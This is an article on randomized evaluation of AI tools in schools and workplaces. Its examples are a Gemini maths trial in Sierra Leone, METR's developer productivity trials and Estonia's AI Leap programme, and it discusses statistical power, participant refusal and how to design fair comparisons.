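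Randomizing classrooms within similar groups recovers some of the statistical power lost by randomizing whole classrooms instead of individual students. In Sierra Leone, differences between classrooms accounted for 35% of the variation in baseline scores, but only about 7% among classrooms in the same school and grade. Because the researchers randomized separately within each school and grade, Fab AI calculated that a trial with 48 classrooms could detect an effect of 0.257 standard deviations. With the 35% figure, the same formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.49.

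### Twelve schools in Sierra Leone

The Sierra Leone trial shows that a randomized pilot can work in difficult conditions. It enrolled 1,763 students in 12 government-supported schools, where two or three students had to share each device. The researchers trained all the teachers before randomly choosing which classrooms would use Gemini. Teachers in those classrooms were to use it in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. A separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

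The gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. By the same conversion, the interval runs from about two months to two or three years, so the trial provides much stronger evidence about whether the lessons helped than about how much they helped.

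The average effect also varied by grade. Students in grade 8 gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while students in grade 7 did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the 48 classrooms were in grade 7, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it is a good reason to test the lessons again before giving them to younger students.

Many teachers taught both kinds of classroom and could have carried ideas from one to the other. The researchers stationed a monitor at each school, and the monitors recorded only two incidents, both involving a student from a comparison classroom who joined a Gemini lesson. Google and Fab AI point out that such sharing would make the effect look smaller. Disappointment among students without Gemini could make it look larger. One teacher had to tell them, "Patience, patience. This is the first phase."

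The trial tested a package of devices, pair work, planned lessons, on-site technical help and Gemini, so a country that bought only the software should not expect the same result. Ghahramani also announced a playbook for other institutions that want to run similar fast trials.

Trials like this are fairly common. Ten of the 14 studies of programmers' productivity in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) were randomized. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial with 69 young programmers over ten sessions and another with 572 students in a single session at the University of Nottingham.

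### When people won't work without AI

Randomization can fail if people refuse to accept their random assignment. METR's early trial of software developers found that AI slowed them down. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Interval |
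|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer figures suggest that AI now saves time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

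METR believes the estimates are too low because the missing developers and tasks are probably the ones that AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving will be 5%, although the average over all ten is 16%.

The comparison stays fair for the remaining tasks if developers withhold a task before the draw, but not if they abandon one afterward. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI were unusually quick, which would also hide some of AI's benefit. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

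METR is considering several alternatives. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or never with it. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants. The remaining options are to study records of real work, write better questionnaires and test what AI agents can do alone.

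METR has since tried two of these. In February 2026, it analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The results implied that staff did these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, which the researcher considers a soft upper bound. The time without AI is again an estimate, and people may give an agent jobs they would never have done themselves.

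The other attempt was a questionnaire, whose respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial. Neither method can replace a randomized comparison, so an institution should run such a comparison before its staff come to depend on the tool.

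### Objections from staff and managers

When there are too few licenses for everyone, a lottery is fairer than first come, first served, which favors whoever sees the email first, though some staff may still object. A trial that takes something away is harder to defend. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment at Corvinus University of Budapest that randomly allowed some students to use AI in classes and exams and forbade it to others. The organizers raised marks in the lower-scoring group until the averages matched, but many students still saw the experiment as a major disruption. An employer can avoid most of these objections by randomizing access to a new tool and keeping the trial out of performance reviews. Staff who need the tool because of a disability should get it without entering the lottery.

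A waiting list adds no time to a pilot that was going to last three months anyway, though managers may still worry that the tool will change before the trial ends. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model behind Gemini after six weeks, and the trial continued. Its result is an average over two models, but the comparison was still fair because both groups went through the same nine weeks. An institution that expands in waves can repeat the comparison with the latest version each time.

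Cost is a fair objection to a full independent trial. The Education Endowment Foundation lists a grant of £433,589 for its trial of Aila, but that is about 4% of what Northern Ireland plans to spend on AI for its teachers. A lottery inside an existing pilot costs far less.

People in the comparison group, who have no license, may use other AI. Suppose the licensed assistant saves 40 minutes a week, a free chatbot saves 30, and 60% of the comparison group uses the chatbot. The comparison group then saves 18 minutes on average, so the trial will find a gain of 22 minutes. This is the gain from adding the license to the tools staff already have, so the evaluator should ask both groups which tools they use.

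Some staff will refuse to give up a tool they already rely on, as METR's developers did. It is better to let them decline before random assignment, and to publish how many did, than to have them ignore their assignment. If many refuse, the institution can instead randomize who is encouraged to use AI or who gets a new feature, because neither requires anyone to stop using AI.

### Estonia's AI Leap

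Estonia's national AI Leap program offered AI tools to nearly all upper secondary schools at once. Teachers got ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025. From late January 2026, students got an app based on ChatGPT that guides them toward an answer instead of giving it. According to Apolitical, Estonia chose national coverage over a few volunteer schools so that all students would have the same access. Between 64% and 90% of students were already using commercial AI tools for schoolwork, so a group with no AI would have been hard to find anyway.

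Equal access did not lead to equal use. TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs the program, reports that 19,674 students had been invited to the app by May 2026. Of these, 12,417 had opened an account, and 5,705, or 29% of those invited, used the app that month. Comparing users with non-users would bring back all the problems of a volunteer pilot. Teachers said they saved an average of 1.8 hours a week, but that figure had no comparison group. Students rated the app 3.07 against a target of 4.2, but only 182 answered, fewer than 2% of account holders.

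Comparing exam results before and after the launch would not help much either, because teachers and students got their tools at different times and many students were already using ChatGPT.

Estonia planned for evaluation from the start. The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, and TI-Hüpe says the study includes more than 9,000 students. Once the app is open to everyone, such a trial has to randomize something other than access.

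A pilot can randomize a single feature of an AI assistant. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Python programming course in Taipei where all 1,047 students had the same lessons and the same AI tutor. The trial randomized only whether an algorithm picked practice problems to suit each student. Such a trial shows whether the feature helps, but not whether the tutor does. The main results cover only 770 of the students, after exclusions for dropping out, suspected cheating and other reasons. If the feature affected who dropped out, the groups may no longer be comparable.

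Estonia could do something similar. Students' main complaint is that the app asks too many questions. TI-Hüpe plans to make the app more flexible in 2026/27 and could release the new version to a random half of students a term early.

Another option is to encourage a random subset of students to use the app. About 7,250 of the invited students had never opened an account. Suppose a random half of them got help setting one up, and that this raised use by 20 percentage points. With about 3,600 students in each group, the study could detect a difference in test scores as small as 0.066 standard deviations. Dividing by 0.2 gives the smallest detectable effect on students who used the app because of the help, which is 0.33 standard deviations. That is larger than the gain in Sierra Leone, so even a national program might be too small to detect a modest benefit this way, unless the help persuaded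 more students to use the app or baseline test scores reduced the noise.

The expansion offers a better chance to show cause and effect. In 2026/27 the program is due to add new tenth-graders and vocational schools, 38,000 students in all, and to offer tools and training to up to 15,000 teachers in basic schools, which cover the first nine grades. TI-Hüpe doesn't expect to publish the main results of the impact study until 2027/28. Training 15,000 teachers will take time, so some schools will have to wait. If Estonia chooses the order by lottery, the schools still waiting can serve as the comparison group that the first year lacked.
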